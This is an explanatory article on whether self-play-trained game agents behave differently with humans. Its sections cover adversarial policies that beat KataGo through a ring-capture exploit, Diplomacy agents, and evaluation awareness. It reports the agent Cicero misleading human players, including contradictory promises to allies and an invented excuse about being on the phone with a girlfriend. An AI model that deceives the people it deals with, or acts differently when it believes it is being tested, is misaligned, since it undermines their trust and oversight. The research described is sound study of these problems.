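# Do AI agents trained against bots behave differently toward real humans?

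## Why training against machines might not carry over to people

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting in a setting such as a game, a road or a conversation. Many agents get most of their practice with other machines. Go programs play against themselves, driving systems practice among simulated cars, and developers test customer-service chatbots on language models that play the customer. The agents later meet people as opponents, partners or users, and may behave differently with them than they did in practice. This depends largely on whether the agent and the person are competing or trying to work together.

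An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, often trained by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward (a point for a win, say), and the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Deep reinforcement learning typically needs orders of magnitude more experience than a person does (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018, *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*), so developers usually train agents in simulation.

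If a task involves a second player, something has to play that role during training. A programmer can write a scripted opponent, which follows fixed rules. In self-play, the agent trains with a current or past copy of itself, so the opposition gets stronger as the agent does. The scripted opponent and the copy are both bots, a word that covers any artificial opponent, partner or user. A developer who has recordings of people can also use behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. The resulting clone can serve as an agent itself, or it can play the human's role as a human proxy, a model or recording of human behaviour that stands in for real people.

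Training adjusts the network only on situations that come up in practice, and those depend as much on the other player as on the agent. When a person replaces the bot, the rules stay the same but the network receives different data. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, describe this as a distributional shift. It can do harm in two ways. The person may bring about positions that the agent never met in training, where its output is more or less arbitrary. Or the position may be familiar, but the person may not make the move that the policy relies on. More varied practice should help with unfamiliar positions, but less clearly with wrong assumptions about the partner. In Carroll and colleagues' cooking game, Overcooked, a planning program that computed its move afresh in every position still did badly with a human proxy.

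### When a mistake helps and when it hurts

Self-play programs have nonetheless beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft without training against them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that competition itself protects these programs, and illustrate this with two small game trees. In both trees, the agent moves left or right, the human then moves left or right, and the game ends with a numerical reward for the agent.

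In the competitive tree, the human wants the agent's payoff to be low, so the agent plans for the worst reply to each of its moves. If the agent goes right, the human's best reply is to go left, which gives the agent 3. The agent's left branch must lead to something worse, or the agent would have chosen it. If the human mistakenly replies by going right, the agent gets 7 instead of the 3 it expected.

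In the cooperative tree, both players want the number to be high. The agent goes left because the human can then go right to reach the best result, 8. If the human goes left by mistake, the reward is 1, the worst outcome in the tree. A human error raised the agent's reward by 4 in the competitive game, but here it lowers it by 7.

The same reasoning holds well beyond these trees. Write $u(x, y)$ for the agent's average reward when the agent follows policy $x$ and the other player follows policy $y$. A pair of policies $(x^*, y^*)$ is an equilibrium if neither player gains by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, an opponent who cannot gain by changing policy also cannot push the agent's reward down:

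$$u(x^*, y) \ge u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The equilibrium reward is a floor. In a game that favours neither side the floor is an even result, so an agent with an equilibrium policy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trace this guarantee to John von Neumann's work of 1928. When two players share one reward, the equilibrium condition means that the partner cannot raise that reward by changing policy alone, and the inequality turns round:

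$$u(x^*, y) \le u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The floor has become a ceiling. With a new partner the agent can do as well as it did in training, or worse.

An agent could also plan for the worst case in a cooperative game. In the cooperative tree, it would go right to avoid the 1. But this treats the partner as an enemy and gives up the 8 that a competent partner would have helped it reach.

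The competitive guarantee applies only to a policy that has reached equilibrium, and a trained network may only come close. Some forms of self-play never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains to beat its latest copy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, such as chess, but in other games it can cycle and leave policies that are easy to exploit. The guarantee also sets only a minimum result, not how much the agent will win by against a weak opponent. A policy built to exploit that opponent's particular weaknesses may win by more.

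The guarantee also requires exactly two players. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a three-player example in which payoffs still sum to a constant. One player can relax or defend, while the other two can attack that player or each other. If the two attackers fight each other in training, the first player can relax without loss, and no player gains by changing policy alone. If two new opponents both attack the relaxed player, that player takes a loss from each attack.

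Most dealings between people and machines fall outside the case the guarantee covers. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states that zero-sum games are rare. Self-play can still succeed without the guarantee, though. MacQueen and Wright note that self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker, where it does not apply.

### Conventions

Cooperation can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. In a game that MacQueen and Wright use, two players each choose *a* or *b*, and each scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. One agent learns in self-play to choose *a*, and another, in a separate run, learns to choose *b*. Each policy is perfect in self-play, but the two agents score 0 when paired with each other. Each agent has learned a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if the other player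 follows it too.

MacQueen and Wright measure the exposure by "vulnerability", the reward in training minus the worst reward the same policy could get with new players. Vulnerability is 1 in the matching game. In Carroll and colleagues' trees, it is 0 for the competitive tree and 7 for the cooperative one.

Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of self-driving cars that train together in a virtual town. The cars may learn never to crash into one another and still drive on the wrong side of the road for the country where they end up. Bakhtin and colleagues consider language the clearest case. Agents that invent a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, however much computing power they had, because the reward doesn't favour English over any other language.

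Agents can do worse with an unfamiliar partner even when that partner is another bot. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents trained in separate runs under identical conditions. The researchers then swapped partners between runs, a procedure now known as cross-play. In one simple game, the average reward fell from 30.44 with the original partner to 20.03 with a partner from another run, a loss of 34.2%. It did not fall in two other games, which seem not to have needed coordination. A human partner is also unfamiliar, and may be slower, less consistent and used to conventions that no training run produced.

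### Three senses of "behaving differently"

The simplest reading of a report that an agent behaves differently with people is that it acts the same way with everyone but gets worse results with people. Researchers can test this by freezing the policy, pairing it with bots and with people, and comparing the scores. A drop is not enough by itself, because people may be weaker players than the bots and would lower the score of any team they joined. To account for this, Carroll and colleagues trained one agent directly with the proxy that stood in for people in the test. That agent scored lower than self-play agents do with each other, but far higher than self-play agents did with the same proxy, so human weakness explained only part of the drop.

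An agent may instead adjust to the kind of partner it infers, without any further training. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, stress that a network with fixed parameters can still react to its partner, because its input includes the partner's earlier actions. Researchers can test for partner inference by putting the agent in the same position after different histories and checking whether its actions differ. If the agent is inferring its partner's type, the difference should grow as it sees more of the partner's moves. It should also treat a bot and a person the same way if they make exactly the same moves.

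The remaining possibility is that the agent responds to a label or a belief. Someone tells it that a human is present, or its surroundings suggest this, and its actions change even though the partner behaves the same way. To test this, researchers can introduce the same bot to the agent once as a person and once as a program, changing nothing else. A difference on the first move, before the partner has done anything, cannot be a response to the partner's behaviour. This is the most awkward case for people who test AI systems, because a model that can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave differently in real use.

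People also react to knowing that a teammate is a machine. They may trust it less or watch it more closely, and a careless researcher would attribute this to the agent's behavior. Bakhtin and colleagues removed much of this problem by keeping every player anonymous in their tournament of the board game Diplomacy.

### What a human proxy can and cannot show

Researchers use proxies for human players because tests with people are expensive and hard to reproduce. Dizdarević and colleagues built theirs to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. Each agent entered in their challenge plays 1,000 games with the proxies, while Bakhtin and colleagues' whole tournament with people had 200 games.

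A proxy may be trained on little human data. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen layout, divided them into two sets and trained a model to imitate the players in each, one for training agents and one for testing them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses those recordings. Its proxy for the final test was trained on five recorded trials in four of the layouts and three in the fifth.

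A clone copies what people did in recorded situations and can make serious mistakes in new ones. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone take a random action. Bakhtin and colleagues note that clones play worse than the people they copy in chess, Go and Diplomacy. Dizdarević and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by training their Hanabi clones further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human style.

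A bot trained to imitate people can miss their rare habits. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) computed how often each play in the card game Hanabi should fail if players took hints only literally. Experienced players have a convention by which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. When people played a card straight after a colour hint about another card, they failed 61.3 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicts. A bot trained to imitate such players failed 5.7 points more often than predicted, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, although it had learned the most common convention well. Plays of the rare kind make up only about 1% of its training data.

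That result has limits. The clone learned from 1,700 games, and in a parallel series trained on an AI player's games, cloning improved with more data. Fukushima and Puphal did not test Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies, which learned from over 100,000 games. Two copies of the clone scored zero in every game together, so the clone was instead paired with an AI agent that seldom uses this convention, which may explain some of the loss. Still, a proxy can resemble people on average and miss what distinguishes them from machines.

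People also learn during a game, and a simple clone does not. In Overcooked, the self-play agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted to them. A proxy can therefore make an agent look worse than it is. User simulators, the language models that play the human side of a conversation, more often make an agent look better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that most general-purpose simulators gave a customer-service agent a higher success rate than real people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions, depending on how hard the task was, and larger errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Because the errors vary in direction and size, no standard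 correction can be subtracted from a proxy score.

How much this matters depends on the kind of difference being tested. For an agent with a fixed policy, a proxy gives a rough estimate of the drop in performance with people, and a small human trial can check it. If the agent infers what kind of partner it has, the proxy works only if it reproduces the cues the agent uses to tell people from bots, and those may well be the rare habits that cloning drops. If the agent responds to a belief that a human is present, a good score with a proxy may show only how it acts when it believes its partner is a machine.

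## Go: self-play programs against human opponents

Self-play programs have a strong record against people in two-sided competitive games, where the zero-sum guarantee should protect them best. In Go, ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, according to Wang, Gleave and colleagues in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). In two-player poker, Libratus beat top professionals using counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program repeatedly plays itself and shifts towards the choices that would have worked better. OpenAI Five reached superhuman play in the team game Dota 2 without human games to copy, according to Straka, Lisý and Schmid in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their own agent for the online strategy game Generals.io trained only against its current copy and beat the two strongest human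 players 189–67 and 32–18.

Stratego took longer, because players hide the identity of their pieces from each other. DeepMind's DeepNash, which used self-play to approach an equilibrium, won 84% of its games against human experts on the Gravon platform in 2022, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Stratego Master*. In 2025, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues described a much stronger program, Ataraxos, in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. It had played 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

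Niemeijer knew the program's strategy was fixed, so he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* quotes another former champion who considered this a large handicap for the program. But one person has little time to search in twenty games, and a weakness can stay hidden for much longer. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used the program KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaws they later found in it.

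### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it, learned the game through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, the program uses the network to search a tree of possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much the program searches.

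Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary began with a random network and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, a normal self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, but the adversary used KataGo's. The researchers could query that network but had no access to its weights. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program, so they started with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to later versions and deeper search as the adversary improved.

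A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary set up positions in which KataGo passed while behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

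The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original, unpatched KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move, a setting the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

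Although the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, it is a poor Go player. The researchers put it on a public Go server for a month, and novices could beat it. A stronger all-round player than KataGo would have beaten those novices, so the adversary must be winning through something specific to KataGo.

The adversary exploits KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the adversary places a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

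### From the adversary to human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against two other superhuman programs without retraining it. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and a player that loses to novices would normally win no games against superhuman programs.

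Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and learned its strategy well enough to play it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. Pelrine didn't discover the weakness himself, however. The adversary program found it first, after training equivalent to more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor.

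KataGo applied the same policy to every opponent, and it did not detect that Pelrine was human or play differently because he was. Pelrine and the adversary both won by leading it into positions where that policy was weak. A person who plays ordinary Go against KataGo still loses, and a bot that follows the ring plan wins, so it would be too broad to say that KataGo does worse against people.

### Why the zero-sum guarantee did not help

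The guarantee covers Go, but only for a policy at equilibrium, and KataGo's is evidently far from that. In the notation used earlier, the exploitability of a policy $x$ is the gap between the equilibrium reward and the worst reward that any opponent can force on it:

$$\text{exploitability}(x) = u(x^*, y^*) - \min_y u(x, y).$$

An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can compute a Go program's exact exploitability, because the game has roughly $10^{172}$ states, but any opponent that beats the program provides a lower bound. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the equilibrium reward is 0.5. KataGo won about 2.7% of its games against the adversary at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that setting is at least 0.5 − 0.027, or about 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

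The proofs that self-play converges to an equilibrium apply to idealised versions of it. A real training run covers a tiny share of the possible positions, and which ones it covers depends on the moves played by two copies of one network. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, since one copy will come across them and exploit them, and the other will learn to defend. The ring is harder to find because one copy would have to work towards a capture to which its own network assigns a very low probability. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, likewise suspect that playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration.

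KataGo's developers tested part of this explanation when they tried to repair the program. They began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way in December 2022. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched only 32 visits per move, so lack of practice was part of the problem. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring attack. KataGo had learned to handle the examples but had not learned to recognize the general danger, which a novice can understand from a short explanation.

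### Attempts at defence

Tseng and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Wang's, tested three defences. The first was the developers' own repair, which by then had run for longer and used more positions, including some that online players had found. The second was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it could beat the new KataGo or reached a computing limit. KataGo played about 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go.

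The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's main developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

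They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Type of attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Long ring | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | Long ring | 4% |
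| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring around a very small group | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

All of the defences failed, some worse than others. More search stopped the long-ring attack almost completely. The May 2024 version lost 56% of games to its new adversary, while the original KataGo, using far less search, had lost nearly all of its games. Defending against an attack that does not change is also easy. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had practised against. But the attacker can keep training too, usually with less computing than the defender. The long-ring adversary needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat, and the one that won 42% of games needed 26%.

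The gift attack exploits a separate weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from capturing back. KataGo trained under that rule, and its network receives a direct signal marking the moves the rule forbids. The other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these variations about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo could defend against one and still lose to another.

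The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are not the cause, or at least not the only one. The program lost 2.5% of games, at 512 visits, even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but their experiment can't separate it from a more general limit of deep learning, because the vision transformer also learned through self-play.

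One proposal is to train against a much larger and more varied set of attacks. The main obstacle is the amount of computing required, since finding the attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Methods that train against a population of different opponents, or that aim more directly at an equilibrium as DeepNash does, might find the ring attack without human help. Another proposal is to keep updating the program while attackers look for weaknesses, so that a player like Pelrine could no longer count on a winning plan working again.

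## Diplomacy: one algorithm, two outcomes

KataGo only faces one opponent at a time. The board game Diplomacy normally has seven players, but there is also a two-player version with the same map and rules. Researchers have trained the same self-play algorithm on both versions, so comparing the results shows what changes when an agent needs allies.

In the standard game, each of seven players controls a European power just before the First World War. The map has 75 locations, including 34 supply centres. Players start with three or four centres and one unit for each, and a player wins by holding 18 centres. If the game ends in a draw, a common rule scores each player in proportion to the square of the number of centres they hold. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

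On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring location, carry an army across water, or support another unit. Equal forces block each other, so most attacks need support, and a player with three or four units often has to get it from another player. Support counts only if it names the exact move the other unit makes. In the full game, players negotiate privately before each turn, but their promises are not binding. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and can signal only through their orders.

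### How DORA learns

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learns the game through self-play, without human data. The first difficulty is the number of choices. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a player often has more than $10^{20}$ ways to combine orders for all their units. DORA uses one neural network to propose promising combinations and another to estimate each player's final score from a given position.

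On each turn of self-play, DORA takes up to 50 candidate combinations per player. It simulates the positions they could lead to and scores those positions with the value network. The turn is now a small game with known payoffs, and DORA looks for an approximate equilibrium of it by regret matching, which adjusts simulated players' choices over 256 repetitions of the turn, much as Libratus learned poker. DORA then uses the equilibrium to update its estimate of the position where the turn began:

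$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of position $s$, $\sigma(a)$ is the equilibrium probability of the players' joint action $a$, and $f(s,a)$ is the position that follows. The reward for reaching that position is $r$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This procedure, called value iteration, spreads information about who wins backwards from the end of the game, one turn at a time.

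The proposal network learns to predict $\sigma$, so later searches start from better candidates. DORA also searches for good moves that the network would never propose. It makes small changes to its current candidates by giving new orders to units near one location, and keeps a changed candidate if it does better against the equilibrium.

Here too, the proof of convergence covers only an idealised procedure in two-player zero-sum games. Seven-player Diplomacy may have many incompatible equilibria.

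### Two players: better than the best humans

The two-player version pits France against Austria. Five players ranked between 1st and 29th on the site webDiplomacy accepted an invitation to play DORA and could practise against it as much as they liked. Over 26 official games, DORA averaged 87%. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is the harder side.

Good players randomise their orders to avoid being predictable, so luck has a large effect over so few games. The researchers removed some of this luck by estimating, after each turn, how much better DORA's chosen orders had turned out than its average choice would have. With that luck subtracted, the score fell to 78%, still far above the 50% expected in an even match.

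But DORA had not reached an equilibrium. When the researchers froze it and trained another program to exploit it, that program won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA searched for extra moves during play. As in Go, a policy that beat the best human players still lost to an opponent trained to exploit it.

### Seven players: a stranger at the table

For the seven-player game, the researchers trained DORA with the same basic algorithm, but used a smaller network and some shortcuts to reduce computation. They tested it against two earlier programs, DipNet and SearchBot. DipNet is a network trained to imitate human orders. SearchBot combines networks trained on human games with a one-turn search for an equilibrium. Both are stand-ins for human players, so these tests did not yet show how DORA would do with people.

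Each test put one copy of a program among six copies of another:

| Single player | Six other players | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

Taken alone, DORA's 11.0% score among SearchBots could just mean that SearchBot is the better player. DORA scored 22.8% among DipNets, above an equal share of 14.3%, but DipNet is weak, and SearchBot scored more than twice as much as DORA against it.

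The two runs of DORA, which used the same algorithm with different random seeds, are more informative. Each run's player scored far below par in games against six copies of the other run's player. General weakness cannot explain both results, because a stronger player should have scored above par against six copies of a weaker one. Each player's skill against its own copies did not carry over to games against the other run's player.

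Incompatible conventions can explain why DORA does badly against six copies of another program. Suppose two players want to attack a third. Either one can move while the other supports, and both arrangements work equally well. If DORA has learned one arrangement and its neighbours have learned the other, DORA will support a move that nobody makes. Meanwhile, its six opponents coordinate smoothly with one another. Unfamiliar positions probably hurt DORA too, since the six copies largely determine where the game goes. But DORA's two-player version coped well with unfamiliar human play, so unfamiliarity is less likely to be the whole explanation.

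One remedy is to start self-play from networks trained on human games. When Bakhtin and colleagues tried this, their best version scored 36.3% among six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. That version kept drawing its candidate moves from the original human-trained network. When the researchers let training change the candidates too, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%. Self-play made the agent much stronger at first, but then seems to have moved it away from play that fitted its human-like partners.

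### An anchor in human play

To stop this drift, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Their method, piKL, first trains an anchor policy $\tau_i$ to imitate people. A player with policy $\pi_i$, facing others with policies $\pi_{-i}$, then maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

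The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows large if the agent often chooses actions that people almost never choose. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent only pursues reward, and when $\lambda$ is very high, it only imitates people.

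Like regret matching, piKL imagines the turn many times and adjusts each player's policy. In the form that Bakhtin and colleagues used in 2022, the policy on repetition $t$ is

$$\pi_i^t(a) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right\},$$

where $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average reward that action $a$ would have earned so far, and $\kappa$ is a smoothing term that shrinks towards zero. Once $\kappa$ is negligible, the rule becomes $\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. The agent starts from how often people choose an action and raises or lowers that frequency according to the reward.

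Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, although B is worth 0.05 more on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL still chooses A about 85% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$ that falls to 6%, and with $\lambda = 0.0001$ the agent practically always chooses B. If two orders are equally good, however, the rewards cancel and piKL chooses between them in the same proportion as people do, even when $\lambda$ is tiny, which is what an agent needs to follow a convention.

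In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that piKL with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With a weaker anchor, $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than search without an anchor. DORA's most likely order matched the human choice only 29.1% of the time. In chess and Go, a related form of search with the right amount of planning predicted human moves better than pure imitation did, which makes sense if people plan ahead and an imitation network does so poorly.

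Bakhtin and colleagues then built this idea into DORA's training loop, replacing regret matching with piKL and keeping the anchor fixed throughout. During each search, their agent, Diplodocus, repeatedly draws a $\lambda$ for each player from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, to represent a population in which some people follow habit and others calculate carefully.

For its own orders, Diplodocus uses the lowest value, 0.0001. A realistic prediction of other players has to include their habits and mistakes, but the agent gains nothing by making the same mistakes. Its orders can still fit human conventions, because it chooses them in response to what it expects people to do. On the first turn it uses a higher value, 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like human ones.

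The method needs enough human games to train the anchor. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which applies the method to Hanabi, gives this as its main limitation. But researchers have since anchored driving policies with a small amount of human data.

### Two hundred games with people

The tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues held in 2022 replaced the proxies with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six people and one agent. The players knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour so that they would have less reason to collude. Four agents played 50 games each:

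| Agent | How it was trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | To beat a copy of human play | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 |

The ranges are one standard error. DORA ranked 32nd among the 43 participants with at least five games, on a rating that also accounts for opponents and starting positions. Its score is close to par, so it did about as well as an average player in this group. That is still much worse than in the two-player game, where the algorithm beat the world's leading players.

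Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third. The researchers caution that 50 games each are too few to show that either is better than the best humans or clearly better than BRBot. In a larger test among bots, the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%, while BRBot scored 18%. BRBot had learned to exploit an imitation network, including blunders that people seldom make. Diplodocus models people as usually avoiding very bad moves.

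Three expert players then reviewed games without knowing which agent had played in them. They criticised DORA for attacking too many neighbours at once, misjudging what people would do and failing to expect revenge. One also saw avoidable blunders when DORA was working alone, so conventions may not fully explain its poor results. All three would have preferred one of the Diplodocus agents as an ally, but they disagreed about which, and one considered Diplodocus-Low very weak.

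DORA used the conventions it had learned from playing copies of itself in every game, and Diplodocus had a built-in model of human play from the start, so neither had to detect that its opponents were human.

### Cicero: adding conversation

In the full game, an agent also has to negotiate in a language that people understand. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent built by Meta. To teach Cicero to negotiate, Meta fine-tuned a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on messages from about 40,000 human games.

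A separate planner chooses the orders. It uses piKL to predict what the other players will do, with an anchor that depends on the conversation as well as the board. Cicero then selects its own orders with a lower $\lambda$. The language model receives the planned orders for Cicero and for the person it is writing to, and writes a message consistent with those orders. Several filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

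Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it adjusts to what a partner writes. In one published example, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and withdrew its own fleet. When England replied with hostility, Cicero estimated about a 90% chance of an attack and used the fleet to attack. But Cicero planned only for the current turn and did not model how a message might affect trust later in the game.

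Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. The opponents did not know that an AI was playing, and none of their messages during the games suggested that they suspected it, though one person voiced a suspicion afterwards.

The developers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The design partly supports this, because each message reflects the orders Cicero plans at that moment, but nothing makes it keep an earlier promise after the plan changes. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game records and found cases that look worse than a change of plan. As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England if anyone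 invaded there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. After a ten-minute outage in another game, it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

These examples show that Cicero could mislead people, but not how often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games. Each had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Software extracted the moves that players promised in their messages and compared them with their actual orders. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people. People did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero.

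These rates are all rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance. Still, they give no sign that Cicero was more treacherous than the people it played with. Its rate towards its own copies was 0.57%, slightly lower than towards people, but the comparison rests on 77 and 53 flagged messages, and the difference could easily be chance. Cicero's listed inputs also contain nothing that marks a player as human or machine.

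Cicero was less persuasive than people. When it suggested a move that a human player had not planned, the player adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. A copy of Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. Copies held 59% of the seats, so one would have won about 14 games by chance, and they may have benefited from shared conventions, as DORA's copies did.

Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute Cicero's success mainly to strategy. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player only 0.2 supply centres on average, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. This result may understate how much conversation helps with people, because copies of one program can often coordinate without it.

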